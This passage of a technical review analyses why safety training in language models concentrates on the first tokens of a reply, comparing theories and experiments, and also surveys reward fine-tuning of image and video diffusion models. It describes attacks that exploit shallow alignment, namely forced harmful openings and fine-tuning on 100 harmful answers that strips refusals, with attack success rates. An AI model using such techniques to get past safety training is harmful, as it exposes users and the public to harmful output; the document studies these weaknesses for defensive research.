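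Young's claim would hold in the example if the base model always finished what it started, because the first step would then settle the outcome and the optimum would leave the second step unchanged. But the base model finishes with a probability of only 0.95, so the outcome is not fully settled and the optimum changes the second step too. The claim therefore holds "regardless of optimization quality" only when the outcome is fully settled. In practice, training may still usually produce the shallow result, because real runs are short and stay close to the base model's behaviour. Young's proposed remedy, an added penalty for failing to recover from harmful openings, makes sense either way.

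Young's theory also averages the KL divergence at each position over the model's own replies, whereas the measurements it is meant to explain, by Qi and colleagues, were taken along harmful answers written by another model. At the exact optimum above, the divergence averaged over the model's own replies is 0.76 at the first step and 0.28 at the second, but the second step's divergence rises to 2.46 after a forced opening. The same model would therefore look shallowly aligned by Young's measure and deeply aligned by the other. Qi and colleagues found low divergence at later positions in harmful answers, which is stronger evidence of shallow alignment than Young's equilibrium result can account for. Slow learning in rarely visited states could account for it. So could the supervised stage of training, where Lyu and colleagues derive a similar concentration from the base model's confidence in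 continuing a reply.

### Shared weights and an untested prediction

An appendix to Young's paper drops the assumption of separate parameters. There is then only one change to the weights, and for small λ it is

change in weights = −λ × F_total⁻¹ × (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)

where F_total is the Fisher information summed over all positions. Young divides the resulting KL divergence at a position into a functional part, driven by the position's own gradient, and an incidental part that comes from gradients elsewhere. Beyond the harm horizon only the incidental part remains.

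Young then argues that incidental changes do not matter for safety. The proof shows that, beyond the horizon, the change in a token's log-probability has zero covariance with expected harm. But expected harm is constant there by assumption, and a constant has zero covariance with anything. A change that made the model abandon every harmful reply at token 20 would pass this test, and so would one that made those replies more detailed and dangerous. Neither change can affect the score if the opening has already fixed it.

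The proposition therefore does not establish how the model behaves after a harmful opening it would not have chosen. People who worry about forced openings care about a different harm score, one that falls if the model stops and refuses partway through. Under such a score, the opening does not settle the outcome, so the proof does not apply.

Young predicts that, past the harm horizon, an aligned model should differ measurably from its base model, with a KL divergence above zero. Yet after a harmful opening, it should be about as likely as the base model to produce a recovery token, one that turns the reply towards refusal. If the positions had separate parameters, the divergence would be close to zero. Researchers could test this by giving both models the same harmful openings of various lengths and recording the divergence and the recovery probability at each position. As of December 2026,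 nobody appears to have published such a test.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured the divergence between aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B over about the first 20 tokens of replies to HEx-PHI requests. The divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. This agrees with the first half of the prediction, though 20 tokens may not extend past the point where harm is settled. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one were mostly line breaks, punctuation and other formatting, as one would expect from incidental change.

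The same study contains evidence against the second half. Bach and colleagues changed how the aligned model picks tokens, lowering the score of each token that the base model favoured more, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerates whatever difference training has made. With harmful openings of four tokens, the attack success rate dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most general benchmarks moved by no more than two percentage points. If the differences after a harmful opening had nothing to do with safety, exaggerating them should not have helped so much. The openings were short, however, so the benefit may come from positions where safety training still had a direct effect. Bach and colleagues also did not compare the aligned model's chance of recovering with the base model's.

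Reward training can produce a quite different divergence profile in models that reason before answering. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains such models for safety with rewards that a program can check, and reports that KL divergence from the base model stays high across token positions on safety data and low on general data. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that reward training changes only the first few tokens. It is compatible with Young's formula if reasoning delays the point at which the outcome is settled, since that would spread information about harm over more positions. Young's warning about late divergence still applies, because a model can differ from its base at every token and be no better at recovering. The low divergence on general data suggests that the change is specific to safety-related requests rather than a side effect spread evenly over all text.

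## Why supervised training also concentrates on the first tokens

Young's reward argument does not cover supervised fine-tuning, which sets a target at every token of a refusal, including those past the harm horizon. In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues traced the same concentration on the first tokens in supervised training to how well the base model already predicts the later targets.

### What the loss teaches at each token

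Softmax turns the model's raw token scores into probabilities. As a result, the loss pushes the target token's score up by 1 − p, where p is the target's probability, and pushes every other token's score down by that token's own probability. The upward push falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99.

The closest direct measurement comes from training on harmful answers instead of refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers and recorded the loss and gradient size at each position. Both were much larger at the first few tokens, where the targets are least predictable because an aligned model is very unlikely to begin a harmful answer. The result fits the idea that the training signal depends on how predictable the targets are, but it does not show that refusals produce the same profile in a base model.

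### Autoregressive consistency and the theorem

Lyu and colleagues call a base model autoregressively consistent on a set of texts if, for every text in the set and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Their standard example is computer code, where syntax leaves few choices. They assume the property holds for the data used in safety training, both refusals and harmful replies.

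The next step concerns the softmax Jacobian, a table of how strongly each probability responds to each raw score. If ‖A‖ is the size of this table (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), then at any position after t_c

‖A‖² ≤ 1 − p² < 2ε

Suppose the raw scores respond to the weights with a strength of at most C. By the chain rule, the probabilities at late positions then respond to the weights with a strength below C × √(2ε), wherever the update came from. Training on the first token affects every later position through the shared weights, but a small update barely changes a prediction that is nearly certain.

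The theorem extends this to K steps of ordinary gradient descent, for either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. If the model is smooth and the steps are small, late tokens stay nearly certain throughout training, their contributions to the gradient stay small, and their final probabilities lie within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. The proof proceeds step by step, showing that each update moves the late predictions only slightly, so they are still nearly certain at the next update.

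For DPO, the assumption must also hold for harmful replies, because the loss includes the rejected reply. Unlike supervised training on refusals, DPO sends a training signal into the middle of harmful text. But if the base model assigns a probability close to 1 to each late harmful token, the push against that token is just as weak as the push towards a late refusal token.

### Testing the theorem

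Any reply satisfies the definition trivially if t_c is its last token, so the theorem is informative only if t_c comes early and the model is close to certain after it.

Lyu and colleagues checked this on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They recorded the probability that the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each next token. For both kinds of reply, this probability rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than close to 1. They note that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings mean the same thing. They present the result only as evidence for a "soft" analogue of their assumption.

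The mathematics gives no protection at that level, as the table shows.

| Probability of the target, p | Push from the loss, 1 − p | Response of p to its own score, p(1 − p) | Lyu and colleagues' ceiling on ‖A‖, √(2(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

For any set of probabilities, ‖A‖ is at most 0.5, so the ceiling adds no constraint until p exceeds 0.875. A token's probability also responds most strongly to its own score when that probability is 0.5, so the probabilities of the measured late tokens are about as easy to change as they could be.

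Refusals also contain far more late tokens than early ones. Qi and colleagues quote the start of a 325-token refusal. If its first five tokens each get a push of 0.9, they total 4.5. The other 320 tokens total 160 at a push of 0.5 each, and 3.2 at a push of 0.01 each. So even at p = 0.99, the late tokens together could supply about 70% as much signal as the opening. The bound in the proof has the same weakness, since it grows in proportion to the number of late tokens.

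These totals are correct only if all the pushes act in the same direction, and pushes on late tokens may largely cancel. Suppose half the refusals in the training data continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5. Each "help" example pushes "help" up and "assist" down by 0.5, and each "assist" example does the reverse, so the pushes average to zero. In general, the average push on a token is the share of training examples that continue with it minus the probability the model gives it. Pushes on the opening tokens don't cancel, because nearly every example pushes towards the same few refusal phrases and the base model gives those phrases too little probability.

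This suggests a weaker condition than the theorem's, in which the base model can be uncertain how a refusal continues as long as its uncertainty matches the real variety of refusals. Lyu and colleagues do not make this argument, and their measurement cannot test it, because an average probability of 0.5 could reflect either well-calibrated uncertainty or error. A better test would compare the base model's loss at each position with a fine-tuned model's loss, using refusals that neither had seen. The gap would show how much there was to learn at that position.

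Other evidence supports the softer version of the idea. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor of a model's output, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It usually fell as the text went on, in both base and aligned models. Aligned models had branching factors two to five times lower overall, and the gap was widest at the start, where the figure could drop from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also fell quickly in base models given a short opening in the style of an aligned model. Yang and colleagues conclude that alignment mostly steers a model onto predictable paths it already has.

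That conclusion is close to the explanation Lyu and colleagues give, but the main tests used exam questions, news writing and stories, not refusals. The branching factor also measures how concentrated a model's predictions are when it generates its own text. A model can put most of its probability on a few next tokens and still assign low probability to a refusal written by someone else.

### How far the weights may move

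The theorem also limits the learning rate η:

η ≤ [√(ε₀ + ε₂) − √ε₀] / (α × K × G)

Here ε₀ is the value of ε before training, ε₂ is the tolerance for change at late positions, and G is an upper bound on the size of the loss gradient. The constant α measures how sensitive the model can be to its weights and is at least C / √2. Doubling the number of steps halves the permitted step size, so longer training does not increase the total distance the weights may move.

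Much of the conclusion follows from this limit on weight movement alone, since any smooth model stays close to its starting point if its weights hardly move. Predictability does help, because with a tolerance of 0.05, the weights may move about four times as far when late tokens start at a probability of 0.99 as when they start at 0.5. But the theorem would keep late tokens near the base model in both cases.

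The limit also restricts how much the early tokens can change. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds on the opening tokens and prove only that the later positions change little. The assumption is consistent with the proof only if the early scores are more sensitive to the weights than the late ones. Otherwise, with late tokens at 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.05, the permitted distance is too short to change any early probability by more than about 0.10. A refusal opening that began at 0.02 could not rise above 0.12, far below its probability in an aligned model.

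The proof therefore covers only the beginning of a training run. Its bounds are worst cases, so late tokens may well stay close to the base model for much longer than it guarantees. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but Lyu and colleagues used AdamW in their experiments. With AdamW, a small gradient does not necessarily produce a small step.

### The argument from dependency chains

Bach and colleagues (AAAI 2026) trace shallow alignment to the structure of autoregressive training, and give two reasons why early tokens should get a stronger signal. First, early tokens have shorter dependency chains, while the gradient for a later token is diluted as it passes through attention to a longer context. Second, early tokens influence all the predictions that follow, so the parameters behind them receive contributions from many terms of the loss. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens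 Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, adds that early tokens receive "direct supervision".

They assert these reasons without deriving them. They define a suitable measure, the size of the gradient of log P at each position, but report no values for it. They did measure the falling KL divergence between aligned and base models, but that is the pattern that needs explaining, and all three accounts predict it.

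In a transformer, the loss at token 200 reaches the weights through the same number of layers as the loss at token 1, and attention links each position directly to all the earlier ones. The point about dependency chains would instead apply to a recurrent network, where a signal must pass through every intervening step. A longer context may weaken the link to any single earlier token, but that doesn't make the whole gradient smaller. Later tokens also receive direct supervision, because supervised training supplies a target at every position.

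The point about influence is partly right. Activations at early positions feed into later predictions, so gradients from later losses flow back through them. Those gradients train the network to process early tokens in a way that helps it predict later ones. They do not make the early tokens more likely, because the training data fixes which tokens appear. By the measure that Bach and colleagues define, the effect could even favour late positions, whose gradients can flow back through more of the text. All positions also share the same weights, so the extra gradients do not train a separate set of parameters for early tokens.

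Bach and colleagues also argue that errors build up along a reply. Their measure of this multiplies the KL divergence at each early position by that position's influence on later predictions and adds up the results, though they do not compute it for any model. The divergence is largest where safety training has changed the model most, so a large total could reflect successful training as easily as error.

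### What each account predicts

The three accounts agree about stock refusals, which have a fixed opening and a familiar continuation, but differ when the refusals in the training data are less routine.

| Refusals in the training data | Predictable continuation (Lyu and colleagues) | Dependency chains (Bach and colleagues) | Settled outcome (Young) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied in wording | More late signal for each example, though much of it may cancel | Still strongest at the start | No late signal once harm is settled |
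| Long | Weak signal per token, but more tokens to add up | Weakest at the far end | Extra length adds nothing |
| Hard for the base model to predict | Strong signal wherever the model predicts badly | Still strongest at the start | No late signal once harm is settled |

Young's column applies only to reward training. A model trained in both ways could get a signal on late tokens from the supervised stage and none from the reward stage.

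In Young's account, wording matters only if it changes where a response's harmfulness is determined. If a refusal opens with neutral background and declines in its third sentence, the reward signal would move to that sentence. The supervised signal would probably move there too, since a base model may not predict the refusal. Such responses would do little to distinguish the two accounts. Young also notes that a model may commit to harmful content early and then express it in many ways, so the point where the meaning is settled may not match any fixed token position.

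Refusals with an unusual ending would separate the two explanations better. Suppose every training refusal opened in the standard way and closed with the contact details of one helpline, which the base model had no reason to expect. If predictability determines gradient size, supervised training should produce large gradients on those details until the model has learned them. If dependency chains determine it, the gradients on the details should still be smaller than those at the opening, even where the model predicts both equally badly. Reward training should give no signal on the details if they do not affect the harm score. None of the three papers reports such an experiment.

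Even a strong late signal of this kind would provide no direct training in how to stop partway through a harmful answer.

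## Experiments on image and video generators

When an image generator is fine-tuned, a reward function scores the finished picture, and the trainer chooses how many denoising steps the gradient of that score passes back through. Most of these experiments use differentiable rewards, so a program can calculate how the score would change with each pixel and carry that information back into the network.

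Most of the image experiments below start from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, an open text-to-image model, and use 50 denoising steps. They freeze the original weights and train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra weights added to the network. The same LoRA normally acts at every denoising step.

### Where each method cuts the gradient

Memory was the original reason for cutting backpropagation short. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that backpropagating through all 50 steps would take about a terabyte of GPU memory for a single image. Training only a LoRA halves that, and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them brings it down to about 15 gigabytes. The full gradient therefore fits in memory, but it requires extra computation and turns out to be unstable.

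In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) call the full version DRaFT and the truncated version DRaFT-K. DRaFT-K puts a stop-gradient on the noisy image that enters the last K steps. The DRaFT-LV variant trains only the last step, but adds fresh noise to the finished picture several times and trains on each copy to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. They also describe an earlier method, ReFL, which stops denoising at a random point near the end, jumps to the network's prediction of the clean image and scores that. Only the network call that makes the prediction receives a gradient.

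AlignProp, the method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, draws a new K between 0 and 50 for each update, so the gradient includes the final denoising step in almost every update but the first step in only about one in fifty. They cite Tallec and Ollivier's work on random cuts, but their formula leaves out the multiplier that removes the bias.

DRTune, from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, cuts somewhere else. One denoising step has the form

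x_t₋₁ = a_t × x_t + b_t × ε(x_t, t) + c_t × noise

where ε is the network's estimate of the noise in the image x_t, and the sampling algorithm fixes a_t, b_t and c_t. A change in x_t affects the next image directly, through the first term, and indirectly, by changing the network's estimate. DRTune puts a stop-gradient on the network's input, which removes the indirect route. Each step's Jacobian shrinks to the constant a_t, so the signal at any step is just the signal at the finished picture multiplied by known numbers. The trainer can then update a few steps spread along the whole chain without backpropagating through the network at the others. The price is a different bias, since the gradient ignores how later steps would react to a change in an earlier one.

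| Method | Steps that receive the gradient | Position of the stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All 50 | None |
| DRaFT-K | The last K | On the image entering the last K steps |
| DRaFT-LV | The last one, on re-noised copies | On the finished picture, before re-noising |
| ReFL | One, chosen at random near the end | On the image entering that step |
| AlignProp | The last K, with K random | On the image entering the last K steps |
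| DRTune | A few, equally spaced over the chain | On the network's input at every step |

### Early layout and late detail

Reach matters only if different steps decide different things. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain why they should. Flow-matching models are close relatives of diffusion models in which the noisy image is a simple mixture, (1 − t) × picture + t × noise, with t running from 1 down to 0 during generation. Natural pictures have most of their power at low spatial frequencies, meaning broad shapes, while the noise has equal power at all of them. At frequency k, the ratio of signal to noise is

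SNR = ((1 − t) / t)² × 1 / k^α

for some positive α. Suppose α is 2 and we measure frequency so that broad shapes have k = 1. These shapes become as strong as the noise at t = 0.5. Detail sixteen times finer doesn't reach that point until t is about 0.06, when the picture is nearly finished.

Prabhudesai and colleagues looked for this division in a fine-tuned model. They generated pictures with the LoRA switched off for ten steps at a time and compared the results. Switching it off during early steps mostly affected semantic content, while switching it off during late steps mostly affected fine detail. They published the pictures without scores, so the test supports the division but doesn't measure it.

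Savani and colleagues estimated the finished picture at every step, scored each estimate with PickScore (a reward model trained on human choices between images), and recorded how much the score changed from one step to the next. Over 256 prompts, the score changed most in the early steps. However, they averaged the absolute changes, so the result includes drops and estimation noise as well as real improvement.

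### A gradient through one step changes the whole chain

The LoRA uses the same weights at every step, so a gradient that reaches only the last steps can still change the early ones. To test this, Clark and colleagues generated pictures from models trained with truncated backpropagation, using the original model until the last M steps and turning on the LoRA only for those.

The LoRA had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 of the 50 steps before the pictures changed much, even when training had backpropagated through the last step alone. In the reverse test, with the LoRA active only in the first M steps, using it early also helped. These comparisons are visual too, but they rule out the simplest form of locality, in which training changes only the steps that received a gradient, because a small M would then have been enough to produce the fine-tuned style.

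These experiments do not show whether a full gradient would have produced the same early changes. The last step receives a nearly clean image, and what the network learns from it carries over to noisier inputs only because the network processes both in related ways.

### The symmetry test

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on a reward that depends heavily on layout. It measures the difference between a picture and its mirror image, divided by the spread of the pixel values so that a blank picture doesn't score best. A second term keeps the picture faithful to the prompt. They used each method to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 for two hours on four A100 GPUs, and did the same for six other rewards. The table shows three of the seven. HPS v2.1 is a model of human preferences, and its scores and the symmetry errors are averages over 400 benchmark prompts. The last column is a detector's confidence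 that the picture contains books, which training was supposed to remove. This was measured on separate prompts that each name something "and books".

| Method | Symmetry error (lower is better) | HPS v2.1 (higher is better) | Book detection (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, last 10 steps | 0.751 | 39.18 | 0.003 |
| ReFL, last 20 steps | 0.733 | 39.43 | 0.002 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.765 | 39.02 | 0.102 |
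| DRaFT-10 | 0.725 | 37.62 | 0.005 |
| AlignProp | 0.784 | 34.04 | 0.927 |
| DRTune | 0.055 | 40.63 | 0.0001 |

DRTune's symmetry error is about a thirteenth of the next-best method's. ReFL comes within 3% of DRTune on human preference. The table has no row for the untuned model, so we can't tell whether the other methods made the pictures slightly more symmetrical or didn't change them at all.

AlignProp also reaches the early steps, training half the chain on average, yet it had the worst symmetry score of all, so reaching those steps cannot by itself explain the result. Its updates are slow, so it made fewer of them in two hours, and they are also less stable. Wu and colleagues found that without their stop-gradient, the gradient grows rapidly once training backpropagates through about 15 steps. Adding the stop-gradient to AlignProp roughly halved the number of iterations it needed to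 reach a similar reward, and full DRaFT did not learn without it.

DRTune therefore differs from competing methods in its use of computing resources and its stability, as well as in how far back in the sampling chain it trains. An experiment could better isolate the effect of this last difference by training only steps at the end of the chain and keeping the rest of DRTune unchanged. The published ablations instead vary the stop-gradient, the number of trained steps and the point at which sampling ends early.

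ReFL still provides fairly good evidence that reach matters. It backpropagates through a single network call, so its gradient cannot explode across a chain of calls, and it is fast enough to do well on human preference in the same two hours. Instability and slowness therefore don't explain its failure on symmetry. A symmetrical layout probably requires a signal at the early steps, at least within this budget, that is also stable and takes little enough compute to follow.

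Training more steps isn't always better, even with a stable gradient. When Wu and colleagues varied the number of trained steps at equal compute, training about a tenth of the chain (five of 50 steps) worked well.

### Why one step can be enough

Clark and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10,000 updates at each of several values of K, using an earlier version of the same human-preference score.

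| Steps in the gradient, K | Human-preference score (HPSv2) |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.270 |
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 50 (full) | 0.303 |

K = 5 was slightly better than K = 1 for the same number of updates, but each update takes more computation, so K = 1 gave the best reward for the compute. The full gradient did worst. Gradients exploded as K grew, and clipping them (capping their size) helped, but the full gradient still did worse. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw a more severe failure with full backpropagation, where the model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They blame excessive optimisation of the reward, whereas Clark and colleagues stress the exploding gradients, and both could contribute.

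The gradient for K = 1 was also nearly at right angles to the gradients for K above 30. By the measure used earlier for looped language models, truncating to one step therefore loses about 100% of the full gradient, yet training did better without the lost part. In most of those looped models, the backward signal faded with distance, so truncation removed the weaker part of the gradient. Here the signal grows with distance, and the part removed is large but hard to use.

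Differences in what the rewards measure largely explain why the two studies' results differ. A picture can score higher on human preference through richer colour and more detail, and Clark and colleagues report that their tuned models produced more detailed and stylised images. Late steps control those properties. Mirror symmetry depends on where things are, and the last step can't move a tree from one side of the picture to the other. It is misleading to call symmetry a "low-level" reward, as Wu and colleagues do because it compares pixels. File compressibility is also low-level, yet ReFL came close to DRTune on it, with an error of 0.0043 against 0.0038.

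Clark and colleagues also trained the generator to draw animals that an image classifier would mistake for cats. The animals took on cat-like textures but mostly kept their own shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's known reliance on texture, though a gradient confined to late steps would also favour changes in texture over changes in shape.

Changes in content are harder to fit into the account, because early steps are supposed to determine what a picture contains. DRaFT-LV trains on the last step alone, yet in the comparison by Wu and colleagues it cut book detection to 0.10, and ReFL cut it to 0.002. Clark and colleagues removed people from pictures of a farmers' market. They also trained with a classifier for sexual content on the prompt "swimsuit", and the model went from drawing mostly people in swimsuits to drawing the garments laid flat.

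Shared weights may explain why a short reach is enough for some changes in content but not for symmetry, though none of these studies tested this. Making a picture less like a book requires much the same correction at every noise level and for every picture, so a LoRA that learns it on nearly clean images may apply it usefully from the start of generation. The correction needed for symmetry differs each time, depending on what is on the other side of the picture.

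After training AlignProp for 100 epochs on a human-preference reward, Prabhudesai and colleagues report scores of 2.91 for K = 1, 3.14 for K = 10 and 3.30 for random K. Each method got the same number of epochs, which favours methods whose updates take more computation, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed the computing time. The scores also appear to be on a scale ten times that used by Clark and colleagues. If so, Clark's K = 1 model reached about 3.47 on AlignProp's scale, higher than AlignProp's best score, and AlignProp's K = 1 run had probably not finished learning. The comparison with Clark's model is rough because the prompts and model versions differed.

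### One to four steps in a video model

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) applies truncated training to Wan2.1-1.3B, a text-to-video model. The reward comes from a frozen vision-language model, which answers questions about whether a generated video matches the prompt, looks sharp and obeys physics. Training uses 25 denoising steps and backpropagates the reward gradient through the last K. The evaluation uses a separate benchmark, VBench-2.0, whose overall score averages five categories, two of which are in the table.

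| K | Overall | Common sense | Physics | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 52.99 | 55.52 | 48.40 | – |
| 1 | 53.16 | 52.93 | 54.99 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 54.36 | 57.24 | 56.18 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 55.05 | 58.11 | 56.09 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 55.38 | 56.96 | 56.85 | 75 GB |

The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.26 across three runs at K = 4, so the gain of 0.17 at K = 1 is too small to distinguish from noise. At K = 1, physics rose but the other four categories fell. Adding a second step raised the overall score by 1.20. The fourth step added 0.33, which is close to the variation between runs. Memory limited further increases in K.

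A single step was almost useless here, though it was nearly enough for Clark and colleagues. The video questions are about objects, actions and physical plausibility, which late adjustments to texture can't easily supply. The studies also measure success differently. Clark and colleagues report the same score that training maximised, so their results would include improvements that might not show up on a separate benchmark. And a run of 25 steps covers the noise range in larger jumps, so four of its steps cover about as much of that range as eight steps in a run of 50.

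### Giving each step its own credit

Reinforcement learning can train every denoising step without backpropagating through the chain. It adds randomness to each step and makes the random moves that led to good pictures more likely. Flow-GRPO, a widely used version, generates a group of pictures for one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Every step that led to a picture receives the same credit, so an early mistake that later steps repaired gets reinforced along with the repair.

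Savani and colleagues replace this uniform credit with a separate figure for each step. From every intermediate image, they run a quick five-step denoising to estimate the finished picture and score the estimate. A step's credit is its gain, the score after the step minus the score before it. The gains add up to the total improvement:

(r_T₋₁ − r_T) + (r_T₋₂ − r_T₋₁) + … + (r₀ − r₁) = r₀ − r_T

so raising them raises the final reward, given the starting noise. Scaling all the gains together, which preserves the larger early ones, made training faster than scaling each step separately. Both versions eventually reached similar rewards.

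Each iteration of the stepwise method took longer, but training converged 20–40% faster overall. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement, the stepwise method scored 0.71 against 0.68 for Flow-GRPO at the standard guidance setting. It also scored higher on counting (0.70 against 0.64) and position (0.29 against 0.24), where early steps are likely to matter. With guidance turned off, the two methods tied at 0.60. Uniform credit evidently still trains the early steps, but less efficiently.

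A step's gain doesn't include improvements that the step makes possible later. Savani and colleagues tried adding a discounted share of future gains, but it didn't help noticeably. They also describe a concurrent method, Granular-GRPO, that trains only the first 8 of 16 steps. This is almost the reverse of DRaFT-K, because the late steps get no training signal.

### Early signals without backpropagating through sampling

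*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) puts many of these methods into one formula. At each noise level, the network learns to match the base model's denoising direction plus some guidance towards higher reward. DRaFT-K is the case where the guidance is zero at all steps before the last K.

The formula also shows why early guidance is difficult. One method that takes little compute is to predict the clean picture from the noisy one and take the reward gradient at that prediction. When the noise is heavy, though, the best prediction is a blurred average of many possible pictures, and the reward's response to it poorly predicts its response to a finished picture. Lee and colleagues therefore take reward gradients on clean samples and shift training strength back towards the noisy steps, which earlier methods had given less weight.

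*Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the clean picture. The method, SERF, generates a picture, calculates the reward gradient on its pixels, and then adds fresh noise to produce training examples at any noise level. At each level, the network learns the base model's direction plus that reward gradient. SERF doesn't need to pass gradients back through the sampling chain, and it can reuse one reward gradient at several noise levels. It still works when it generates each training picture in only five steps.

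SERF still trains more on the later steps of the process, because Passaro and colleagues draw only a quarter of the training examples from the noisier half of the range. The method also assumes that a change to a noisy image carries through unaltered to the finished picture, which is a stronger simplification than DRTune's. Passaro and colleagues prove that the resulting direction of change is within 90 degrees of the correct one if the finished pictures that could follow from a noisy image form a single Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread. That condition is probably least accurate at the noisiest steps, where the same image can still develop into several different compositions.

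## Where aligned and base models differ, token by token

Researchers could see which denoising steps a LoRA had changed by switching it off for some steps and comparing the pictures. The comparison can be more exact for language models, because per-token KL divergence measures how much a base model and its aligned version differ at each position. The differences are usually largest at the start of a reply, but the implications for safety depend on which text the models are given.

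### Two models reading the same harmful answer

Qi and colleagues measured the per-token KL divergence between the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful answers, and did the same for Gemma-7B. Aligned models rarely write such answers, so the researchers got them by giving all 330 HEx-PHI instructions to a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused.

In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A large gap at the first token is expected, because the aligned model is about to refuse and the base model often isn't. A few tokens into the answer, both models have the start of a compliant reply in context, and they make much the same predictions about what comes next.

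Base models also continue refusals safely, so low divergence late in a refusal would not be worrying. But low divergence late in a harmful answer means that the aligned model's predictions resemble those of the base model, which gives harmful replies to most of these requests. Harmful text is therefore a more revealing test than ordinary text.

However, the profile doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. The developers also trained the aligned models to follow instructions and hold conversations, so part of the early gap probably comes from learning to open a reply like an assistant.

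Qi and colleagues found a similar profile when they undid the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the fine-tuning run on 100 harmful answers described earlier. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original, this time on the fine-tuned model's own replies, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Six gradient steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

### Giving a base model the first words of a refusal

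Aligned models' refusals open very uniformly. Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" for 96.7% of the HEx-PHI requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases for 96.1%. If aligned and base models differ mainly in how they open a reply, a base model that starts with a refusal should behave much like an aligned one. The table gives the share of harmful replies for three of the five refusal phrases that Qi and colleagues supplied to the base models.

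| Model and opening | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no opening supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Base, "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Base, "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| Base, "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Aligned, no opening supplied | 0% | 2.1% |

With the longest phrase, the Gemma base model did slightly better on this test than the aligned version did without any phrase. With only an apology, about one reply in seven was still harmful, perhaps because people sometimes apologise and then help anyway.

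In this experiment, changing the opening was enough to make a base model nearly harmless on these requests. A model with deeper changes would also refuse after a refusal phrase, so concluding that safety training changed only the opening also requires the divergence profile. The judge scored only harm, so a rambling or useless continuation counted as a success.

*ShallowDefend* includes a similar test on newer models, which output a decision before their reply. Forcing the decision to "refuse" made the reply safe in every case, even before the models were trained with the paper's method. But these models had already had ordinary safety training, so the result is less striking than it is for a base model.

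### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that fine-tuning changes little predates this work on safety. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment, and the study used 1,000.

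In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis more directly. They had aligned models answer 1,000 instructions and checked how the base model ranked each token of the answers. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest were mostly stylistic, such as greetings and transitions, along with words used in apologies and refusals. The KL divergence between the two models' token distributions fell as the answer went on.

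*Nudging* (2024) later linked these differences to the base model's uncertainty. The base model gave its first choice a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions in the text, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the aligned model's first choice was outside the base model's top three. This fits the account by Lyu and colleagues, in which training changes little where the base model is already confident.

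Lin and colleagues scored answers that the aligned model had written itself, mostly to ordinary questions, so their results provide little evidence about how the model would continue a harmful answer.

### Differences at later positions

Bach and colleagues looked for base-model preferences that persist late in a reply. They call a token base-favoured if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does. At the first three positions, they counted about 45 such tokens for harmful requests with forced openings and about 30 for harmless instructions. From around position 15 onwards, the counts were 35 and 25 respectively.

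They interpret the later counts as a sign that safety training was incomplete, but the counts alone don't support this. A base-favoured token has a lower probability under the aligned model than under the base model, so the count would be zero at any position that training left unchanged. The 35 tokens therefore suggest that training had some effect well past the opening, and that it affected more tokens after harmful requests than after harmless ones.

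Bach and colleagues measured a fall in KL divergence from about 1.8 to about 0.5, which is better evidence that the later changes are smaller. Another weakness of the counts is that they come from comparing the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which belongs to an earlier release, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with alignment.

### Reasoning models

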